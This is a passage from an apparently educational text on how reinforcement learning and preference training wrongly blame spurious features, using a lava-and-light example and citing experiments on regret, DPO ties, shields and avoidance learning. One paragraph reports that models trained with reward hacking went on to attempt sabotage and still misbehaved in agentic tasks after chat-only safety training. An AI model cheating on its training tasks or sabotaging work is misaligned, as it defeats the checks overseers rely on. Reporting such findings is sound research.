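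A reward model can have the same fault. If it gives lower scores to answers that contain some harmless phrase, GRPO spreads the resulting penalty over the whole answer. DATC also uses the reward model's gradient to locate the phrase and can multiply the penalty there by up to four. More precise step credit would then make the policy learn sooner to avoid the phrase.

Even correct step credit leaves feature credit open. Suppose the passage in the example has a red light over the lava, and the policy for entering has the same two weights as before, both at 0. Counterfactual Shapley gives entering a credit of −0.375, so with α = 1 the update is

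Δθ = −0.375 × 0.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.19, −0.19).

This update is smaller than the first one in the lava passage, but it still assigns equal blame to the lava and the light. Step credit is a single number that multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability, so at any one step it changes the length of the update but not its direction.

Placing the penalty on the steps that earned it can protect features that appear only at blameless steps. If a green lamp hangs beside the bell, one penalty for the whole episode makes the agent less likely to ring bells near green lamps, at least until other episodes cancel the effect. Giving the bell-ringing step a credit of 0 prevents this. But the lava and the red light appear at the same step, so no division of the penalty among steps can separate them.

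## Breaking the correlation in the training data

More passages of the same kinds can't separate lava from light, but a designer can add passages with red lights over safe floors. Suppose, for simplicity, that entering one brings a reward of 0. The delta rule had left both weights at −0.5. In the first new passage, x = (0, 1), so the predicted reward is −0.5 and the error is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. With α = 0.25, the light's weight rises by 0.125 to −0.375. The lava's weight stays at −0.5 because this passage has no lava.

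In the next lava passage the predicted reward is −0.875 instead of −1, so both weights fall by 0.031. This puts some of the blame back on the light, but it also moves the lava's weight closer to −1. The table shows what happens as this alternation continues.

| Passages so far | Lava weight | Light weight |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new kind | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 safe with light | −0.50 | −0.38 |
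| 1 safe with light, 1 lava with light | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| 2 safe with light, 1 lava with light | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| 2 of each | −0.57 | −0.35 |
| 10 of each | −0.82 | −0.13 |
| 20 of each | −0.94 | −0.04 |

In principle, a single safe passage with a light is enough to determine both weights. The lava passages fix the sum of the weights at −1, and the safe passage fixes the light's weight at 0, so the lava's weight must be −1.

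In practice, training takes a limited number of small steps. If one lit passage in 100 is safe, it takes about 1,800 lit passages to bring the light's weight above −0.05, as with the broken lights earlier. If one in 10,000 is safe, it takes about 180,000.

Rare exceptions also reduce a misguided policy's average reward very little. In a safe passage with a red light, the light-blaming policy from the first table earns about 0.1 less than the lava-blaming one. If such passages make up 1% of training, the difference averages 0.001 per passage, which noise can easily hide. A large network could also memorise a few exceptions and avoid red lights everywhere else. The designer should include these passages from the start, because a policy that already avoids red lights seldom enters them.

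### Randomising the spurious feature

A designer can set the light at random in some of the passages, as in the earlier calculation with the do-operator, instead of adding exceptions by hand. In those passages the light carries no information about lava.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 for reaching a coin. All other rewards are 0, even for dying, so the experiment is evidence about credit for a reward, not blame for a penalty. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

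A program generated the levels, so the agents had trained on many different layouts. That variety didn't help, because the coin's position never changed.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin on their way to the end, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. Since an agent can run into a coin by accident, the researchers also estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than that, so training had given the coin some credit.

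A similar experiment in a maze was less encouraging. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which the researchers placed during training in a region at the upper right corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still nearly works when the cheese is close to it, whereas a randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level. For the same reason, moving each red light one step away from the lava would probably help only a little.

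It is also hard to guess which feature to randomise. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so training had assigned most of the credit to colour. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

Randomising features is easy in a simulator, where the designer controls every object, but much harder with recorded data or human writing, where nobody can set one feature independently of the rest.

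### Choosing training situations by regret

A designer who doesn't suspect the lights won't think of randomising them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way for the training program to find the exceptions itself. It uses regret, the difference between the best reward that any policy could expect in a situation and the reward that the current policy expects there. For the policy that blames only the light, the values are:

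| Passage | Best possible | Light-blaming policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, light on | 0 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| No lava, light off | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lava, light off | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| No lava, light on | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.196 |

A program that always chose the passage with the highest regret would start with lava under a broken light. Training there lowers the lava's weight. Once the agent avoids lava, a safe floor under a red light has the highest regret, so the program would build those passages next. It would produce both kinds of exception without anyone identifying the light as a problem.

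Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about a true goal, such as reaching cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching a corner, that lead to the same behaviour in most training situations. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of situations, but only approximately. If the situations that separate the two goals are rarer than this margin of error, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as good enough. For example, suppose that such situations make up 1% of training and that training may stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average. The proxy policy loses at most 1 in each, so at most 0.01 on average. If such situations make up 90% of the mix after training and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, it loses more than 0.45 on average.

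The second theorem concerns training that minimises a policy's highest regret across situations. A policy that can observe which situation it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable highest regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every situation, so it loses at most 0.01 on average in any mix of them.

The first theorem shows that a bad policy is possible, not that ordinary training will find it. To test whether it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in simulated grid worlds, including mazes with the cheese usually in one corner. Agents trained on a fixed mix of mazes learned to pursue the proxy. Methods that approximate minimax regret were more robust. They still failed sometimes, but the more advanced ones failed less often. The agents were rewarded for reaching a goal, so these experiments don't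 test penalties.

Selecting situations by lowest reward would not work as well as selecting them by highest regret. If a passage gives −1 whatever the agent does, selecting by lowest reward will keep choosing it, although the agent can learn nothing there. Selecting by regret avoids this because the passage has a regret of 0.

The method requires a training program that can build the situations that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those situations. If the designer's simulator can't produce a passage with lava but no light, no selection rule will find one. Regret also depends on the best possible return, which the program usually has to estimate.

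### Why preference training keeps weight on spurious features

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats the rejected answer in each pair much like a punished action. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such training affects spurious features.

They study a policy that gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The list φ contains causal features, which determine the quality of the answer, and spurious features, such as its length. For each pair, Δφ is the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. DPO minimises the average of

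−log σ(β θ̃·Δφ),

where θ̃ is the change in the weights since the start of training, and β sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. If the margin β θ̃·Δφ is small, training settles where

Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ, a table of how the feature differences vary together.

Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Suppose that the preferred answer is better by 1 or 3 points, equally often. It is also one unit longer in three quarters of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, regardless of the difference in quality. Then μ = (2, 0.5), and with β = 1 the equation becomes

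5θ̃_quality + θ̃_length = 4
θ̃_quality + θ̃_length = 1.

The solution is 0.75 for quality and 0.25 for length. The model comes to favour longer answers, although nobody preferred an answer for its length. (The margins in this example are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the algebra is the same.)

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are generally not 0 if there is a bias in the averages, as when preferred answers tend to be longer, or if spurious and causal differences are correlated, which they call leakage. Because μ and Σ are averages over the whole distribution, the result holds even with infinite data. Collecting more pairs from the same source only brings the weights closer to the same wrong values.

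The theorem assumes small margins and a policy of this simple form. It also assumes that changing a spurious feature alone wouldn't change anyone's preference, and that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. Even then, it holds only "generically", meaning outside special cases. The equation for θ̃ is that of a least-squares fit to the labels, so length gets a weight only if it improves a linear prediction from quality. One important special case where it doesn't is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about preferences. Under this model, people choose one answer over another with probability σ(θ*·d), where d is the difference in features and θ* is 0 for every spurious feature. For small differences this gives μ = Σθ*/2, so θ̃ = θ*/β and the spurious weights are 0. Length therefore keeps a weight even with infinite data when the labels depart from that model,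 as in the example, where the better answer always wins.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features. One answer in each pair is randomly labeled as preferred, and DPO training then proceeds as usual.

Random labels on tied answers can reduce a model's preference for length, because DPO pushes harder when the label is the opposite of the model's preference. Suppose the model favours the longer of two tied answers with a margin of 2. A label for the longer answer pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12, and a label for the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of σ(2) = 0.88. On average the margin falls with a strength of 0.38. At a margin of 0 the two pushes are equal, so on average the margin stops changing. The causal weights don't change, because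 the two answers have the same causal features.

In the lava example, an ordinary pair would rank an unlit safe passage above a lava passage with a light. A tie would pair two safe passages, one with the light on and one with it off. If the weights start at 0 and β = 2, the equation gives (−0.5, −0.5) without ties and (−1, 0) with any share of ties, the same end points as under the delta rule. Adding ties therefore has the same effect as adding the safe passage with a red light.

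When the spurious feature is only loosely correlated with the preference, ties reduce its weight without removing it. In the answer-length example, the weight on length falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if ties make up 30% of the pairs, and to 0.11 if they make up half. The weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77 and 0.78. For a simple case where spurious features vary equally in ties and ordinary pairs, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most the share of ordinary pairs in the data. They also assume a regularity condition.

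One experiment tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with 5,000 artificial choices between two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in training.

The researchers compared two kinds of tie, each making up 30% of the training pairs. In informative ties, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite extremes of the seven details. In uninformative ties, the details still followed quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table shows how often each model chose the better hotel.

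| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Uninformative ties improved accuracy by 13 points when the correlation was reversed, so part of the benefit doesn't require a strong contrast. Informative ties added another 10 points with the same number of pairs. Puzzlingly, after training with informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. A leftover preference for large lobbies and new buildings can't explain this.

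Even a few ties helped. In a separate series of runs, raising the share of ties from 0 to 10% improved accuracy under reversed correlations by 11.4 points, about half the gain from raising it to 50%.

A test with a small neural network that scored artificial data instead of text supports the claim about the amount of data. Moya and colleagues increased the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000, but without ties, the network's accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25%. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%, but only with the larger training sets.

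The labels are random because always labelling the longer answer as preferred would introduce a new bias. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the existing bias, with a weight that makes the average difference in style exactly 0 at the start of training. This removes the first source of spurious weight but not the leakage, so the method relies on keeping the model close to its starting point.

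All tie training requires someone who can judge that two answers are equally good. In a discussion of the blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter points out that people often can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful checking. Ties based on careful checking can reduce the weight on looking good at a glance, but not the weight on looking good to a careful checker, because both answers in each tie score the same on that feature.

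### Selecting the most useful ties

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore select which ties to train on. They first train a model on ordinary pairs only, then create ties by taking the preferred answer from each of many pairs and changing its spurious features. The trained model scores these ties, and a new model trains on the ordinary pairs plus the highest-scoring ties.

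One score estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, using gradients and the curvature of the training loss. The other score is just the size of the margin m between the two tied answers, which requires only running the model. If spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

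m · tanh(m/2).

A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as a tie with a margin of 0.2. As with regret, the most useful training cases are the ones the current policy gets most clearly wrong.

This formula describes the average tie with a given margin. An individual tie can increase reliance on spurious features, because training also readjusts the causal weights. When Moya, Matlia and colleagues added single ties to the training data of a simple linear model, the gradient-based score correctly predicted in 99.8% of cases whether the tie would help or harm.

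They also tested both scores on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One task was a version of the hotel choice. In the other, the model had to prefer the safe answer to a request, and the researchers had inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. They made ties by removing all emojis from the safe answer. With 500 ties, the accuracies under reversed correlations were:

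| Selection of 500 ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

Selecting ties by margin needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ties. It did about as well as the gradient-based score on hotels and better on emojis, and it took less compute. The gap between selected and random ties narrows as the number selected approaches the size of the pool.

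Selection makes ties more efficient, but researchers still need a way to obtain them. In these experiments, the researchers knew which details of a hotel were spurious and could change them without affecting its quality. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on ordinary preference data, where changing the tone of an answer may also change how useful it is.

### Withholding the feature

If the designer knows that the light is irrelevant, the simplest solution is to leave it out of the policy's input. The policy then has only the lava weight, so every penalty for entering lava changes that weight.

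da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm of this kind, CausalPPO, which ignores spurious features by construction. In a simulated pole-balancing task with an added spurious feature, they report that it removed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap. A near-perfect result is what one would expect, since a policy can't respond to an input that it doesn't use. The difficult part is deciding which inputs to remove.

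In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested feature removal on learned rewards. They trained neural networks to predict which of two recorded robot movements was better, and used each network's score as the reward for a new policy. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target, and the true reward consists only of penalties for distance and effort. With all features available, the network learned a slight preference for high joint speeds, because they happened to correlate with reward in the recordings. The new policy folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Removing the irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the arm's performance, and the more of them remained, the worse it performed.

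Removing the misleading feature did not help in a task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon. The feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was causal and necessary for the task. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the network learned the wrong relation between position and reward. It rewarded movement in one direction instead of a short distance to the mouth. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

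Removing too much information can be worse than removing none. When Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward network, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% with full information. In the lava passage, hiding the light would be a mistake if steam sometimes covered the lava, because the light would then be the only visible warning.

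Withholding a feature also requires it to be a separate input. A camera image has no single input for the red light, and if the designer paints over the lamp in the image, a red glow on the walls may still show that the light is on.

### Whether more data helps

Tien and colleagues also tested the claim that more data doesn't help by training reward networks on three amounts of data. They recorded a simulated expert with varying amounts of random noise in its actions, and labeled the recording with the higher true reward as the better of each pair. The table shows how often policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded, compared with policies trained on the true reward.

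| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 39.7% | 64.7% | 33.0% | 86.0% |

In Reacher and the scratching task, 67 times as much data made little difference. The reward networks trained on the largest set still ranked 93% to 97% of new pairs correctly in both tasks, so their accuracy on similar data did not predict the poor results. The success rate in the feeding task improved a lot but remained far below the rate with the true reward. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward learned from the largest set correctly ranked a policy trained on the true reward above the new policy, so the low success rate reflects a failure to optimise the reward, not a wrong reward.

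The improvement in feeding is consistent with the theorem about infinite data. Moya and colleagues divide the error after a change in the correlation into one part from the limited sample and another from the training distribution. More data reduces only the first part. That part may be large with 780 pairs from 40 recordings, and 324 recordings probably also include more cases where the spoon goes past the mouth. More data can therefore help when it contains exceptions that the smaller sample missed, but there are no such exceptions when lava and light always appear together.

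More data can do harm if the labels are unreliable. Tien and colleagues simulated users who sometimes preferred the worse recording, and found that policies tended to get worse as the number of pairs grew, although the share of wrong labels stayed between 2.7% and 2.9%.

### Safety training on varied prompts

For a language model, the type of prompt can have the same role as the red light. If a company penalizes harmful behaviour only in ordinary conversations, the model may learn to avoid it only when the prompt looks like a conversation, like the table-based policy that blamed only the combination of lava and light.

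In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming tasks in which the models learned to cheat. The models then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. After safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions with tools. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts was effective against the remaining misbehavior.

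The training signal was a learned reward rather than a fixed penalty for each offence, and the experiment compared kinds of prompt rather than individual features, so it doesn't show which property of a chat the model had come to rely on. The company doesn't need to know this if it varies the prompts, as long as they include the kinds of situation in which the model will later work. Adding more varieties of chat would still leave out the agentic tasks.

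## Getting evidence about situations the policy now avoids

Safe passages with red lights can correct the blame on the light only if the agent enters them. Suppose earlier training has produced the policy that blames only the light, with weights of 0 for lava and −4 for the light. The agent then enters a lit passage with probability σ(−4) = 0.018, or about once in 56 encounters. The average update is still p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, so with α = 1 each safe lit passage raises the light's weight by an average of only

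0.2 · p(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.0177 = 0.0035.

At p = 0.5 the correction would be 0.05, about 14 times as large. With the average update at each passage, the agent must encounter a little over 300 safe lit passages before it enters half of them again. By chance, about one such agent in six would not enter any of the first 100.

Mistakenly approaching something is easier to notice than mistakenly avoiding it. An agent might have learned a weight of +4 for a green lamp that now hangs over lava the agent ignores. It enters 98% of the time and gets burned each time it enters. For a reward of the same size, the policy gradient corrects this mistake no faster than it corrects avoidance, because p(1 − p) is the same at 0.982 as at 0.018. Each burn lowers the lamp's weight by only 0.018. But 98 burns in 100 encounters are obvious in any record of the agent's rewards, while an agent that avoids safe lit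 passages leaves about 98 zeros and two small rewards.

An agent that chooses by predicted reward corrects a mistaken liking much faster than a mistaken aversion. Suppose it enters a passage whenever it predicts a reward above 0, and learns by the delta rule with α = 0.25. If it wrongly predicts 0.5 for a passage that gives −1, the prediction falls to 0.13 after one entry and −0.16 after the second, so it stops entering. If it wrongly predicts −0.5 for a passage that gives 0.2, it never enters, so the prediction stays at −0.5.

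### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this bias the hot stove effect and argued that it affects any learner that repeats what has worked, including people and organisations. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such a learner keeps trying the options it overrates, so it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

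The effect doesn't require a mistaken update rule. Suppose that entering a passage gives 1.4 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0.2. Many agents each get two chances to enter, and each enters the second time only if the first reward was positive. Half of them get −1 and stop, a quarter end with an average of 1.4, and a quarter end with an average of 0.2. The mean of their estimates is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.1.

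Each agent has averaged its own rewards correctly, but as a group they rate a good passage as bad. If the passage had always given 0.2, no agent would have stopped taking it, so the effect works against risky options in particular.

Denrell extends the argument to learners that, like the lava policy, try an apparently bad option less often without giving it up. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, includes evidence that people underestimate how trustworthy others are, because someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger avoids the stranger and never finds out. Friends and employers can break the pattern by exposing people to things they would otherwise avoid.

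Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all reduce the bias, but they also make a learner persist longer with options that really are bad. An agent with a lower learning rate would keep entering safe lit passages for longer, but it would also keep entering lava for longer.

### Persistent avoidance in animals

The review *Avoidance learning* describes an experiment in which Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come before shocks. The dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned off the shock for good. A dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* makes this point about Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain prone to anxiety, which avoid shocks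 almost perfectly once trained.

Missing evidence only partly explains why avoidance persists. Solomon's dogs kept avoiding even after hearing the buzzer many times without a shock, which usually reduces fear. Wistar-Kyoto rats stopped avoiding by the end of a session without shocks, then avoided again on the first trial of the next session. Persistence also varies by strain. In *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Sprague-Dawley rats soon stopped responding to the warning signal when the shocks ended, while Wistar-Kyoto rats continued for several sessions.

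Researchers can expose an animal to a situation it has learned to avoid by making avoidance impossible. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to avoid shocks by moving to a platform when they heard a tone. The researchers then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. At the end, rats with 20 days of avoidance training still froze more than rats with 8 days, and their avoidance persisted. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports no such effect, but its rats had only two days of avoidance training, which may explain the difference.

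Longer punishment also makes the lava policy harder to correct. If the light's weight has fallen to −6 instead of −4, the agent enters about one in every 400 safe lit passages it encounters, and the average correction is about 100 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

### Exploration as intervention

An agent that enters a passage it would normally avoid is running an experiment. To tell whether the lava or the light led to the negative reward, it also needs passages that contain only one of them. It can sometimes create these itself, for instance by switching off the light.

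Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, rewarded an agent for creating situations missing from its experience. In their grid world, the agent had to eat food to stay alive and could collect keys to open chests for a reward. In two of the three layouts, it usually held a key by the time it reached the food. A linear model fitted to the agent's experience predicted each feature from the features one step earlier. Because the food sensor was noisy, the model included keys as a cause of better health. The agent could disprove this by using up its key on a chest and then eating.

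Volodin and colleagues trained the agent with three alternative rewards, each based on the current model:

- **Edge:** if the model claims that feature f_i raises feature f_j, the agent receives f_i − f_j, so it gains by making f_i high while f_j stays low.
- **Node:** the agent gains by bringing one feature to a chosen value while otherwise behaving as before.
- **Loss:** the agent receives the model's squared prediction error, so it gains by finding situations that the model gets wrong.

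The program then refitted the model with the new data and repeated the cycle. In the two misleading layouts, data from random behaviour or ordinary reward training rarely led to the correct model. All three methods found the correct model more often in the fixed layout, and the loss method did best because it didn't require guessing which claim to test. In the third layout, which placed objects at random, data from ordinary behaviour was enough to find it.

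Random behaviour would eventually produce every test, but this can take a very long time. If a test requires 20 particular choices in a row between two actions, a random agent makes all 20 about once in a million attempts. Volodin and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest worst-case error across policies, much as minimax regret training selects the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across situations.

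The edge method needs a change to work for the lava passage. Suppose the model predicts a penalty whenever a red light is on, and the agent earns 1 when the light is on and no penalty follows. The agent can collect that reward by going around every lit passage, which it already does. The reward therefore has to count only the passages the agent enters, which makes a lit passage without lava the best choice.

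The study measured whether the model was correct, not whether the agent went on to behave better. The researchers chose the features by hand and didn't test avoidance after punishment. But the study shows that an agent can learn to look for exceptions it would miss by behaving as usual.

### Learning which action brings the punishment

People can also learn about a danger by being told. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 2021) began by testing what people learn from punishment alone. In their game, clicking on either of two planets earned 100 points half the time. After two rounds, clicking on one planet also had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which usually took a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. Clicking on the other planet sometimes brought a harmless ship.

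After three more rounds, 43 of the 135 players strongly preferred the safe planet and the other 92 showed no clear preference. Both groups disliked losing points equally and knew which ship attacked, but despite plenty of experience, the 92 had not worked out which of their own actions brought that ship. They kept clicking on both planets and receiving evidence, so they were not caught in the avoidance trap.

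In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) then told players which planet attracted the pirates. Players had to pass a short test on this before a final round. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with people from 24 countries. The table shows when players began to avoid the punished planet.

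| Experiment | From experience | Only after being told | Not clearly even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, different delays before the ship | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| 2023, different chances of a ship | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 2023, rare large or frequent small losses | 33 | 39 | 22 |
| 2025, rare large or frequent small losses | 70 | 126 | 71 |

Of the 497 players who had not learned from experience, 317 (64%) avoided the planet once they knew. Of the rest, some still attributed attacks to the safe planet even though they had passed the test, and others changed their beliefs but not their clicking. When Zeng and colleagues retested 128 players six months later, most fell into the same group as before. The three 2023 experiments excluded between a third and more than half of the volunteers, mainly for signs of inattention, so the proportions may differ in the general population.

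In the last two experiments, some players had a 10% chance per click of losing 40% of their points, and others had a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss was 4% per click for both groups, but players with the rare, large losses were less likely to learn from experience and more likely to ignore the explanation. Learning from rare losses would also be harder with a policy gradient. The standard deviation of the loss is 12 percentage points in the rare case and 4.9 in the frequent one, so estimating the average equally well would take about six times as many clicks in the rare case.

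### When testing can do real harm

When a penalty reflects real damage, exploration can do more harm than the mistake it corrects. If one lit passage in 100 is safe and the agent enters lit passages at random, it enters lava an average of 99 times for each safe passage it tries. An agent that can see lava can test only the lit passages that look safe, but it may still enter lava hidden by steam.

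Many algorithms keep the agent exploring by adding a bonus for entropy, so that no action's probability falls to nearly 0. With a bonus scaled by τ and a reward difference of −1, the best policy enters lava with probability σ(−1/τ), which is 0.12 for τ = 0.5. If the policy puts all the blame on the light, it enters a safe lit passage with the same probability, and the reward there corrects it six times as fast as when the light's weight is −4. The agent also enters lava 6.6 times as often.

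A designer can instead accept permanent avoidance. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an algorithm that permanently removes any pairing of a feature with an action that has led to harm. An action stays available if any feature in the situation is still paired with it, so to stop the agent entering lava under a red light, the algorithm has to remove "enter" for both the lava and the light. After one burn, the agent therefore never enters a passage marked only by a red light. If some way of acting always avoids harm, the algorithm preserves it, but it ignores the rewards the agent gives up.

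A simulator lets the agent test its avoidance without damage, as long as the simulated lights and lava behave like real ones. Designers can also supply examples of danger. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulated street where fatal moves end the episode without a penalty. They trained a separate network on 38 short image sequences that approached danger and 38 that did not. The agent then received a negative reward whenever its recent observations resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

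Without these examples, episodes lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. With low and middle resemblance thresholds, they lasted 129 and 135 steps, but with a high threshold only 108. The agents rarely reached their goal, and their average task reward was at most 0.001 in every condition. An earlier method that used single images gave a small penalty at almost every step. Its agents survived only 61 steps, because dying also ended the penalties. The choice of examples matters as much as the threshold. If every dangerous sequence contains a red light and no safe one does, the network may learn to recognise the light and penalise the agent for being near it.

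A shield is a program that checks each action against a model of the environment and blocks those that are too risky. The agent can then attempt a dangerous action without suffering the result. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in a two-player version of the game Snake. Some of the shields also gave a penalty of −100 for each blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games an agent with a risky playing style won after training. The thresholds set how much risk the shield allowed during training.

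| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty for blocked actions | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

Agents that trained behind a shield did worse when they played without one. Without penalties, they had no reason to learn which actions were unsafe. Penalties helped, but the shielded agents still did worse than the agent that had experienced its own crashes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield penalised moves too long before the collision they might cause, which made the reason for the penalty harder to learn.

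In the lava passage, a penalty of −1 for a blocked attempt changes the weights just as a burn does, lowering those for lava and light equally. But the shield lets a designer make the agent attempt half of all passages without real harm. An agent that learns to predict rewards can use each of these forced entries in full. A policy gradient gains less, because an unbiased update has to multiply each result by the policy's own probability of the action, divided by the probability that the agent was actually made to use. At a weight of −4, forcing attempts makes safe lit entries 28 times as frequent, but each counts for 1/28 as much, so the average correction is still 0.0035.

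All of this depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the model treats a red light as a sign of lava, the shield also blocks the lit passages that are safe. The agent then never receives the 0.2 reward that would correct its mistake, and each attempt to enter makes it blame the light more.

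## Testing which feature a trained policy blames

Someone who controls the policy can give it a safe lit passage as input and read off the probability of entering, without waiting for the agent to encounter one. The test is also harmless for a passage that contains lava, because the agent doesn't have to enter it.

### Presenting each feature without the other

The table compares three policies that behave alike in training. The first has weights of −1.5 each for lava and the light, and the second has −3 for lava and 0 for the light. The third is a network that, like the table-based policy in the first section, has learned to avoid only the combination of lava and the light.

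| Passage | Blame shared equally | Blame on lava | Blame on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, light on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No lava, light off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lava, light off | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| No lava, light on | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training contains only the first two kinds of passage. The last two distinguish the policies, and a tester needs both. A tester who tried only the safe lit passage would measure 0.50 for both the second and third policies, although the third walks into unlit lava half the time.

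The rates also measure how strong the blame is. For the first policy, the log-odds of entering, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 in the empty passage and −1.5 in the safe lit passage, so the light's weight is −1.5. For the third policy, the light changes the log-odds by 0 over a safe floor and by −3 over lava. A feature's effect in a large network can also depend on the rest of the scene, so each test result applies to the scene tested.

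Removing the suspected feature from a punished situation is a weaker test than presenting it alone. Suppose the light and the lava each have a weight of −4. The agent enters a lit lava passage with probability 0.0003, and switching off the light raises this only to 0.018. A tester who counts entries would see almost none either way, because the lava alone is enough to keep the agent out, and might conclude that the light doesn't matter. But over a safe floor, the same light reduces the probability of entry from 0.5 to 0.018.

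If the tester can't read the probabilities, or if the agent turns away several steps before the passage, the tester has to count entries. The number of trials needed for each policy is about
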